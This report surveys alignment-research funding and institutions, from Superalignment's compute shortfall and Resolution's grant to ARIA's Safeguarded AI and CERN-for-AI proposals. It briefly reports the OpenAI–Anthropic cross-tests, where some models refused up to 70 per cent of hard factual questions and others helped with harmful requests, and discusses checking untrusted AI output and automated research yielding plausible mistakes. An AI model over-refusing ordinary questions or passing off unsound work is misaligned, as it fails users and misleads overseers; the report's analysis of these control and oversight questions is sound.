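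The team lasted ten months. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people who knew the team's work and reported that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's managers reviewed compute budgets every quarter and routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas. When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work.

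Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about the cause. Several said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing an approach based on rigorous testing and quick feedback, which suggests that they had also come to prefer work on models under development to theories about future ones.

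According to one source, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 per cent in each of the first three years and 17 per cent in the last. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until mid-2026 without breaking its word. To check such a promise, outsiders would need a published baseline, a timetable and a right to see the company's records. OpenAI's announcement provided none of these, and researchers who had joined because of the promise could do little about it except resign.

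Compute should count towards the size of an alignment effort only once researchers have it. By that measure, Superalignment was a team of a few dozen people with an ordinary departmental budget.

Sutskever went on to found Safe Superintelligence. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist that put the company's total reported funding at $8 billion, which is eight times the loose threshold for scale and not far below the strict one. But the company fails the purpose test because its main aim is to build the system that alignment researchers worry about. It describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

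### Resolution and the case for more theory

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving left AISI to start Resolution, a non-profit. His co-founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. They first called it Sequent but dropped the name about two weeks later because a friend's start-up was already using it, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

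AISI's alignment team had run the Alignment Project. The departures may partly explain why the second round, due that summer, never opened, though the timing doesn't prove a link.

The $160 million comes from Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of this, $108 million is a base grant. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the two sides first spoke. CERN's founders needed nearly five years, but they had to persuade a dozen governments.

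Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Sixty people would cost $30 million a year at $500,000 each, a guess that allows for high pay in California. The base grant could support them for about three and a half years if Resolution bought no compute, but it plans to buy a lot, both for experiments and for using AI models as research assistants. It has ruled out large training runs.

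Resolution's launch post has a section headed "Alignment is not on track", but in the text Resolution calls it "unclear" whether alignment will be ready in time for superintelligence, which it thinks may arrive within a few years. Its main complaint is that AI companies mostly find bad behaviour, train it away and move on, without learning when the fix will stop working. Resolution wants reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that good behaviour in tests will carry over to long tasks in the real world.

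It also argues that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that staff who arrive with other ideas get drawn into urgent work on current systems. The founders were recruiting and raising money when they wrote this. But Irving has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so he knows the pressures he describes, and the companies' own admissions about the limits of their methods support the argument.

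Resolution plans to look for two kinds of reason. One is a better scientific account of how neural networks learn. If researchers could work out from the training data and the training procedure that a certain outcome was impossible, they could rule out some kinds of misalignment in advance. The other is a mathematical guarantee about what happens when training goes on for long enough. Let *p*(*n*) be the probability of unsafe behaviour after *n* units of training, and let *ε* be the highest probability that people are willing to accept. An asymptotic guarantee states that there is some number *N* such that

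*p*(*n*) ≤ *ε* for every *n* ≥ *N*.

A proof of this kind can establish that *N* exists without revealing what it is. If *N* turned out to be a thousand years of training, the guarantee would hold but have no practical use. Mathematicians have proved such results for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to do so. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplified assumptions and then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can.

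Debate, a method that Irving helped to develop, illustrates the difficulty. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone picks the winner. Lying is meant to be a losing strategy, because the opponent can point to the false step. Even if a theorist proved that two perfect players would both end up honest, training produces imperfect players and may never get them to that point. Resolution thinks that learning theory, Timaeus's speciality, could show which outcomes training can reach.

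Resolution argues for putting many theorists in one organisation partly because groups that compare notes every six months would do so only six times in three years, which may be all the time there is. Several research directors will choose their own problems and staff and report to Irving, so the structure resembles a small version of the directing body that the strict coordination test requires.

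The plan has drawbacks for the rest of the field, some of which Resolution acknowledges. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and Resolution may hire them away from smaller groups. It does not plan to train beginners. A researcher who moves from AISI to Resolution may get more done there, but the move does not increase the number of alignment researchers, so $160 million of new money buys less than $160 million of additional research.

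Resolution's founders want to be free to raise the alarm if they find that alignment is harder than people think, and they expect this to be easier from outside the AI companies. But staying outside means they have no guaranteed access to the most advanced models. They expect companies to demand strong security before sharing such models with an independent group, and sometimes to refuse even then. Superalignment's members, by contrast, worked beside OpenAI's best models but could not get enough chips to study them.

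Before the grant, Resolution said it wanted to raise $100–150 million at first and at least ten times as much later if its methods worked. The later sum would be at least $1 billion, enough for Resolution to pass the loose test of scale by itself.

Two smaller institutes have since taken similar approaches. Shafi Goldwasser, who advises the Alignment Project, founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, formerly of OpenAI's safety staff. RESI takes cryptography as its model. Cipher designers used to patch their ciphers each time somebody broke them. Modern cryptographers instead define exactly what an attacker must not be able to do, then prove that a scheme prevents it as long as some mathematical problem is hard to solve. RESI wants equally exact definitions for AI safety, along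 with proofs of what cannot be achieved. Defining a safe superintelligence is likely to be much harder than defining a secret message, though. The institute has not yet chosen topics for its working groups.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and announced that he would join OpenAI. In September he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute has $10 million from Coefficient Giving, plans to hire dozens of theorists and will begin its first research term in January 2027.

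At least three new organisations and many of the Alignment Project's grantees are looking for mathematical grounds for confidence. Resolution hopes for formal ties with similar groups, but each organisation sets its own agenda. Coefficient Giving funds two of the three new organisations and could do some of the coordinating. This concentration of funding is also a risk, because Resolution has no other funder yet.

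### A British programme that changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

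The method has three parts. Researchers first build a mathematical model of whatever the AI system will affect, such as an electricity grid. They then write a specification of acceptable behaviour. It might limit how much more likely a blackout becomes when the system acts than when it does nothing:

P(blackout if the AI acts) − P(blackout if it does nothing) ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is the extra risk that people have agreed to accept. Finally, somebody has to produce a certificate, a piece of mathematics which establishes that the system meets the specification.

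The standard example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number *V* to every state the grid could be in. *V* is zero when the grid is stable and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling over time, much as a ball with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom of a bowl. If such a function exists, the grid has to settle. Finding one can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the function while a small, trusted program checks it.

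This is an attractive answer to the problem that checking AI systems' work could take as much effort as doing it, but it shifts the difficulty to getting the model right. A proof about the grid covers only what is in the model, so if the engineers left out a way for transformers to fail, the proof will still be valid but the power may still fail. Ammann accepts that people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions closely, and the programme spends part of its money on tools to help them.

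In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team that would train specialised AI systems to use these methods. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected all the applicants, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon. He and a colleague got the chief executive's approval to cancel in a single call. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to the mathematical tools.

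ARIA then made a larger change, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the software on Android phones. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

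ARIA decided within days to stop funding something companies were about to build anyway and spend the money on something else. Several governments would probably have needed months to agree on this. But the change moved the programme away from alignment. Software with no security holes is valuable because it is harder for a misaligned agent to attack, but it doesn't make the agent do what its user intended. ARIA also dropped the part of the original plan that depended on other countries, which a national agency can promote but cannot bring about by itself. The programme ends in late 2027.

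### LawZero's two governments

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, no longer has a single sponsor. On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to CAN$300 million, roughly US$220 million, to develop Scientist AI, which one of the Alignment Project's grants also supports. This is the largest government commitment to any alignment organisation discussed here, and it would exceed Resolution's grant if paid in full. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as CAN$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which add up to slightly more than the announced maximum. Canada has apparently promised LawZero 150 times the CAN$1 million it gave the Alignment Project.

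The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes the February 2026 declaration in which the two governments first mentioned LawZero as a possible area of cooperation. They announced the money seven months later, which is quick by the standards of international science. Until then LawZero had depended on donors. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that it raised US$30 million from them at the start and later won a grant from the Gates Foundation.

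LawZero will use the new money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026). It expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other companies' models and to speed up scientific discovery. LawZero is a borderline case for the purpose test because it is building a capable AI system of its own. It probably passes, because the central aim of the design is to leave out the goals that make other systems dangerous.

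The ministers who announced the money spoke at least as much about sovereignty as about safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked about building AI "on Canadian terms", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned jobs. Such arguments help to get a budget approved, but they may also make it harder to add partners, since each new government will want an office, a data centre or some influence over the research. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It now has to resist that pressure with two governments as major funders.

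Two members of the US Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft AI bill in 2026 that would give the government's AI testing center $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises the draft but doubts that Congress will pass it. The bill would leave the center with much the same kind of work. The center would license private auditors to judge whether frontier developers' precautions were adequate. A developer might do more alignment research to satisfy the auditors, but the bill's main purpose is oversight.

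### Cooperation between rival companies

Competing companies have occasionally worked together on safety. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. Each relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the difficult factual questions OpenAI asked them. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with harmful requests in simulations, while o3, a model trained to reason at length, did well. A rival is a useful examiner because it brings different tests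 and has no reason to be lenient. But neither company examined the other's training data or earlier checkpoints, and the exercise evaluated existing models rather than researching new methods.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also joined several charitable donors in October 2023 to create the AI Safety Fund. The fund started with just over $10 million, mainly for outside researchers who develop ways to test models. That is less than a tenth of Resolution's base grant.

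Developers seem to find it easier to share tests than to pay jointly for alignment methods, as one would expect of rivals.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Superalignment's plan to automate alignment research has outlasted the team. Resolution argues that the plan has become feasible for two reasons. AI agents have been good enough at programming to run experiments since late 2025, and more recently models have begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of Paul Erdős's long-standing conjecture about distances between points in a plane.

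Besides proving stated theorems and running specified experiments, research requires deciding which theorems are worth proving, and Resolution admits that current models are worse at this than the best people. It expects to start with fairly ordinary arrangements in which researchers and AI agents take turns adding to a large piece of work.

The main danger is work that looks like progress and isn't. Resolution's answer is to use both theory and experiments as checks. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 candidate results, of which 100 are sound, and that a check passes every sound result but also one in five of the others. After one check, 280 results remain and only 36 per cent of them are sound. A second check of the same quality, if it makes different mistakes, leaves 136, of which 74 per cent are sound. In general, if a share *q* of the candidates is sound and each of *k* independent checks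 lets through a share *f* of the unsound ones, the sound share of what survives is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*ᵏ).

If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, it adds nothing and the figure stays at 36 per cent. A proof and an experiment are different enough that they should share fewer mistakes than two similar experiments would. Even so, some errors will pass both checks, particularly errors of judgement about what a result means. Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, even with AI systems that are honestly trying to help, and it cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think* by Bowkis and colleagues.

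Headcount is therefore a poor measure of an alignment effort. The Alignment Project looks several times larger than Resolution by number of people, since its money could employ as many as 270 for a year, while Resolution plans for 40 to 80 staff with more than four times the money. Resolution may well produce more if AI agents can do useful research, but if the agents mostly generate plausible mistakes, its staff could spend much of their time finding them. Headcount can mislead even without automation, as it did for the 25 people left on the Superalignment team, who lacked compute. A fair comparison would count the people working on alignment, the compute they can use and the share of the machines' output that passes checking. Nobody outside these organisations knows that share, and the organisations may not know it either.

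A programme with one sponsor fails the participation test by definition. LawZero has two governments behind it, but the loose threshold is three. Resolution passes the tests for purpose and launch, but it has less than a fifth of the $1 billion needed to pass the test for scale, and it coordinates only its own research and that of the few groups it may fund.

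## How much is spent on alignment research worldwide

Nobody publishes a worldwide total for spending on alignment research. The closest figures cover AI safety as a whole, which includes policy work, security and training for newcomers. Foundations gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give more than three times as much in 2026. Governments have committed much less. AI companies may spend at least as much as foundations, but they don't publish the amounts.

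### What foundations give

The largest foundation in the field is Coefficient Giving, which also funds Resolution. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (attracting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

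Much of this money will reach researchers in later years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If the average grant made in 2026 lasts two to three years, $1 billion of commitments will pay for about $330–500 million of work a year.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on a forum for effective altruists, lists eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, but many of them are guesses. Its 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, is double the $177 million by which the total on Longview's website grew in the first half of the year, so one unusually large grant in the spring would count twice. The digest also lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the foundation's own figure is $351 million, perhaps because the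 digest includes public grants from two funds that cover a wider range of work.

Some money appears in two rows because the funders give to one another. A bigger problem is that much of the money pays for things other than alignment. The digest includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, whose programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people as well as the safety of models. In March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants over a year, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) lists health research, jobs and mental health among the main uses. The foundation's earlier promise of $25 billion has no deadline.

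Still, funding has clearly grown. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017, and $550 million is about sixty times that. The difference in methods between the two estimates can't explain a gap this large. The $100–500 million a year used earlier to set the scale test now looks too low for AI safety as a whole. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments would reach the loose threshold by themselves if they all went to alignment research, but not all of them do.

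### Why company spending is the largest unknown

Anthropic comes closest to publishing a figure. It has said that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. The share was 12 per cent for research driven by AI systems, The Indian Express reports in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company's IPO prospectus does not say how much it spends on safety research, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

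To turn the 6 per cent into dollars, let *C* be what Anthropic spends on computing in a year and *r* the share of it that goes to research instead of serving customers. Safety computing then costs

0.06 × *r* × *C*.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*. Doubling that gives a *C* of about $17.9 billion. Safety computing then costs about $270 million a year if *r* is a quarter, or about $540 million if *r* is a half. Both values of *r* are guesses, and one week may not represent the year. But the result suggests that one company's safety computing, before salaries, could cost as much as all eleven funders gave in 2025.

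Even if companies disclosed all their spending, the total for alignment research would depend on what each company counted as safety. Training a model not to invent data, for example, makes it both better aligned and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably put that work in either its safety or its product budget.

| Type | Funder and purpose | Amount | One-off or yearly | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
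| Governments | Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | One-off | Committed; includes company and foundation money |
| | Canada and Germany, for LawZero | Up to about $220 million | One-off | Committed |
| | ARIA, for Safeguarded AI | £59 million (about $79 million) | One-off | Committed; part now goes to security |
| | British and American AI institutes | About $90 million | Yearly | Estimated; mostly evaluation |
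| Foundations | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Yearly | Committed |
| | Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Yearly | Estimated; includes $160 million for Resolution |
| | Ten other funders, 2025 | About $150 million | Yearly | Estimated |
| | Ten other funders, 2026 | About $780 million | Yearly | Estimated |
| | OpenAI's non-profit, for superalignment research at Berkeley, 2024 | $950,000 | One-off | Spent |
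| Companies | Anthropic, computing for safety research | $270–540 million | Yearly | Estimated, from the guesses above |
| | OpenAI, for the Alignment Project | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | One-off | Committed; included in the £27 million |
| | AI Safety Fund, shared with charities | Just over $10 million | One-off | Committed |
| | Other research inside developers | Unknown | Yearly | Not published |

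The figures in the column can't be meaningfully added up, because they cover different years, count some money twice and include much besides alignment. Only the Berkeley grant is reported as already paid, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) cites the non-profit's tax records for it. The other figures are promises, budgets and estimates.

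### How many people work on it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The author listed 67 active technical organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an "intuitive guess" at the number of staff in each.

Readers soon found problems with the study. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. The data listed 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought the true number was over 40. The author conceded that the method could miss many company employees who work on safety only part of the time.

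Another reader noticed that the study had raised its estimates for past years and suggested that the current figure might also be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The author replied that the new version covers more organisations and assumes each one always had its present number of staff, which inflates the estimates for early years. That weakens the reader's argument, but the missing company staff still point to an undercount. A range of 600 to 1,200 people for 2025 seems reasonable. The number doing alignment research in the narrow sense is smaller, because the study also counts work on problems such as jailbreaks.

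The columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson calls her count a "rough estimate" in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Her total equals more than half of the 600 technical researchers, but the two counts probably use different definitions.

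Staff costs provide a rough check on spending. If each researcher costs $300,000–500,000 a year including overheads, which is a guess, 600 researchers cost $180–300 million a year, excluding computing. That is consistent with foundations giving about $550 million to a broader field and companies paying their own staff.

### The comparison with industry spending

OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was worth £5.6 million or $7.5 million, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate:

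- £27 million × 7.5 ÷ 5.6 = about $36 million.
- $10 billion ÷ $36.2 million = about 277, so it would take 277 funds of this size to meet the strict threshold for scale.
- $725 billion ÷ $36.2 million = about 20,000.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. At $725 billion a year, the four companies spend as much as the Alignment Project's budget every 26 minutes.

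This ratio shows what the industry is willing to pay for, but not how much alignment research the world needs. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the ratio rose by 77 per cent in a year, although the mathematics of alignment became no harder. Data centres also last for years and serve paying customers, while a theorist needs a salary and a modest amount of computing. Working out how much alignment research is needed would require knowing which problems remain and what solving them would cost, which nobody knows.

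Anthropic's 6 per cent is better evidence of priorities because it compares two uses of the same resource inside one company. Anthropic appears to use nearly sixteen times as much research computing for other research as for safety. That doesn't prove that safety gets too little, since some safety research needs few chips.

### What limits the field

People who think money is the bottleneck can point to work that funders turn away. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. AISI funded at most 7.5 per cent of the applications to the Alignment Project, and 60 of the 101 it shortlisted. At the average grant of £450,000, the other 41 would have cost about £18 million.

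But UK AISI has not said how many of the 41 it would have funded with more money, so the share of good applications it turned down is unknown. The AI Safety Fund chose its latest recipients from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A low success rate there would be just as ambiguous, because many of the proposals may have been weak.

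The Alignment Project's figures also suggest that money alone would not produce an effort on the scale of $1 billion. If AISI had funded all 800 applications, regardless of quality, at the same average grant, it would have spent £360 million, or about $480 million. A billion-dollar programme would need many more applicants or much more expensive research.

In August 2023, four donors gave $143,000 through Manifund, a funding platform, to launch Timaeus, whose researchers later helped to found Resolution. *Regranting in 2026* argues that this success alone justified all of Manifund's similar grants, which total $5.2 million. That standard is generous, because it measures success by the size of a later grant rather than by any result in alignment. But the case does show that a new group can fail to start for lack of an amount that would be small for a large foundation.

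The best evidence that people are the bottleneck also comes from Coefficient Giving, which says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Its own growth depends mainly on staff time, because staff have to assess each grant. It has also launched a call for people to found new organisations, described in its *Project Tailwind*. A foundation with money to give has some reason to blame a shortage of people, but it would have no reason to advertise for founders if it had enough of them.

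Funding has grown much faster than the workforce. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical researchers grows by 21 per cent a year, which would mean about 500 in 2024 and 730 in 2026. On those estimates, Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from about $340,000 per researcher in 2024 to about $1.4 million in 2026. Multi-year grants and spending on computing exaggerate the change, and the workforce may have grown faster since the study. Even so, after a fourfold increase, a lack of money could not still be the only problem unless funding was very scarce at the start.

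Money can attract people to alignment research, though slowly. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries and buy more computing power, and prefers to fund them now because they need time to hire. Higher salaries increase the number of people in the field only when they attract people from outside it, such as mathematicians or capabilities researchers.

No one knows how many researchers would be enough. The headcount study suggests that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, and gives Apollo's workforce and Newton working alone on gravitation as the two extremes. A reader replied that too few people would be a worse mistake than too many. That is persuasive if one thinks the danger is near, since a surplus costs only money.

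Anthropic's finances suggest that money is not the main constraint on safety research at the richest developers. The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is more than 3,600 times the cost of the Alignment Project. But safety research there still competes with model development for chips and skilled staff. Researchers outside the companies need a developer's permission to access unreleased models and training data, however much funding they have.

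Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. This gives some support to the view that good ideas are scarce, since a company with that much money would presumably spend more if it knew what would work. But a prospectus is a cautious legal document, and the uncertainty may be as much about profits as about science.

The balance could shift again if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving projects that AI wealth will then add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The projection covers all causes, and nobody has promised the money. If 1 per cent went to alignment, the field would get $400 million a year, and a shortage of researchers and access would probably limit it more than a shortage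 of money would. Stan also points out the risk that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on their share prices.

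## Proposals for an international AI laboratory

A joint laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI", could put alignment researchers, chips and advanced models in one place, so researchers would not need a company's permission to run an experiment. Governments have discussed such a laboratory for years, but no group of them has built one.

In a 2017 New York Times article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an international AI project modelled on CERN. He thought that university groups were too small for the hardest problems and that companies had little reason to work on them. He suggested that the project teach machines to read with real understanding, which isn't alignment research.

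The idea of an international AI laboratory spread in 2023. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, campaigns for one. Its page *CERN for AI* lists press coverage from that summer, including a letter to the Financial Times that dismissed the talk as "just rhetoric". A year later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does.

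Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once said that the world would eventually need a CERN for AGI to coordinate safety research. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, he called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Supporters of an international laboratory and supporters of an inspection agency now compete for governments' attention.

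The name causes confusion because it covers projects with different aims. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. Some would give scientists in other fields shared computing power. Others would create a European competitor to the American companies, a centre for safety research and testing, or a joint project to build the most advanced AI in the world. A laboratory for scientists could achieve its purpose, for example by helping to discover a cancer drug, without doing anything for alignment.

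Three proposals are detailed enough to compare. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a coalition of companies and countries in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. The International Center for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a European institute, and *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues (2024), sets out a budget for it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes an international body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI.

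| | Coalition | European institute | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Companies and countries, led by the United States | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Any state that signs the treaty |
| Budget | Not given | €30–35 billion over three years | Not given |
| Research | Security and safety, then AI beyond human level | Trustworthy AI and its uses | Safe designs, then more capable ones |
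| Security | Protection against the best state hackers | Strict for sensitive work, light for the rest | Isolated from the internet, with vetted staff |
| Control | Shared, with wider consent for bigger decisions | A board of member governments | Member states |
| Other developers | Free to continue, at least at first | Free to continue | Banned above a limit on compute |

### A coalition of companies and countries

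Brundage wants the United States to lead from the start. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would join early because they already share intelligence with the United States. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also join early because they are essential to making advanced chips. The European Union would be a partner. He thinks the coalition could not put off the question of China's membership for long.

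The companies would begin with small contributions. One might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a rival would match it, and the first would then raise its commitment to 3 per cent. If the rival then backed out, the first company would have risked only 3 per cent. Members could also sign conditional commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed.

The coalition would work on security first, because building a powerful model carefully achieves little if someone can steal it. Brundage wants it to reach level 5 on a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Level 1 protects against amateurs, and level 5 protects against most top-priority operations by the best state hackers. At present, he writes, no AI data centre is both large and secure. The members would design tamper-resistant chips, build large secure sites and perhaps ask the US National Security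 Agency to keep trying to break in.

Safety research would come next. Companies would test each other's unreleased models, and the coalition would use AI systems to speed up safety work under human supervision. It would also let scientists around the world study the inner workings of the most advanced models, through special interfaces or site visits, but not take the models away. Grantees of the Alignment Project have no such access. Governments and the public would help decide how much risk to accept, such as whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is low enough to justify a more capable system.

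The members would only then pool their compute and technical secrets to build AI well beyond human level. They would share the benefits through remote access, weaker models that anyone could download, and solutions to problems in fields such as medicine. Brundage calls building such a system the most dangerous part of the plan, although he thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than the present race.

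Brundage presents the plan as one scenario that deserves study. It gives no budget, and he isn't sure what to do about military AI. He suggests keeping technical secrets separate so that one leaker could not reveal them all, but concedes that this might make it impossible to win outsiders' trust.

### A European institute

Juijn and colleagues put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, mostly for equipment. They budget €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each, €5 billion to connect them, and €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff at an average cost of €500,000 a year. Energy would cost €1.5 billion and other running costs would come to €1 billion. (Their stated assumptions about electricity give about €0.9 billion for energy, which would hardly change the total.) The chips would sit on no more than five campuses,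 because chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly.

*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, describes an institute that would carry out foundational research, train large models, develop applications and design hardware. The institute would spend at least a quarter of its staff and compute budget on foundational research, which includes interpretability and designs with mathematically provable limits on a system's behaviour. The think tank wants this minimum because funding tends to shift towards work that produces quick results.

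A quarter of €31.5 billion is about €7.9 billion, much more than any existing alignment programme has. Some of it would pay for more reliable reasoning, which companies want anyway. The other three-quarters could go to projects such as managing electricity grids or discovering new materials.

The institute would run several research programmes at once and accept that most would fail. The think tank suggests that success in one programme out of ten could justify the whole enterprise. Juijn and colleagues propose between three and ten programmes. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 27 per cent with three programmes and 65 per cent with ten. These figures depend on the programmes being independent, and Juijn and colleagues criticise companies for copying one another's methods, which makes it more likely that all of them will fail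 together.

A board of representatives from the member governments would control the institute, advised by two panels of experts. Companies could pay for research and advise on it but would have no vote. The founders would be members of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could later buy a cheaper membership with access only to less sensitive work.

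The institute would publish its early models for anyone to use, license riskier ones to approved companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, where customers could use but not copy them. For the most sensitive research, Juijn and colleagues recommend security levels 3 to 4 on the RAND scale. That might not be enough if the institute succeeded in building a frontier model, which would likely be a top-priority target for a foreign intelligence service.

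### What the European Union has paid for

European spending under the CERN name has had a different aim. The Commission's scientific advisers backed an institute called EDIRAS to help scientists use AI, and a Commission official told Science|Business that the most likely route was a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, with expansion from 2028. CLAIRE and euRobotics, a robotics association, had asked for €100 billion over six years.

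The Commission launched a pilot called RAISE in November 2025 with just over €100 million, about a thousandth of that request. RAISE mainly supports the use of AI in science. Its plans also mention safe AI, but it seems to have no separate budget for alignment.

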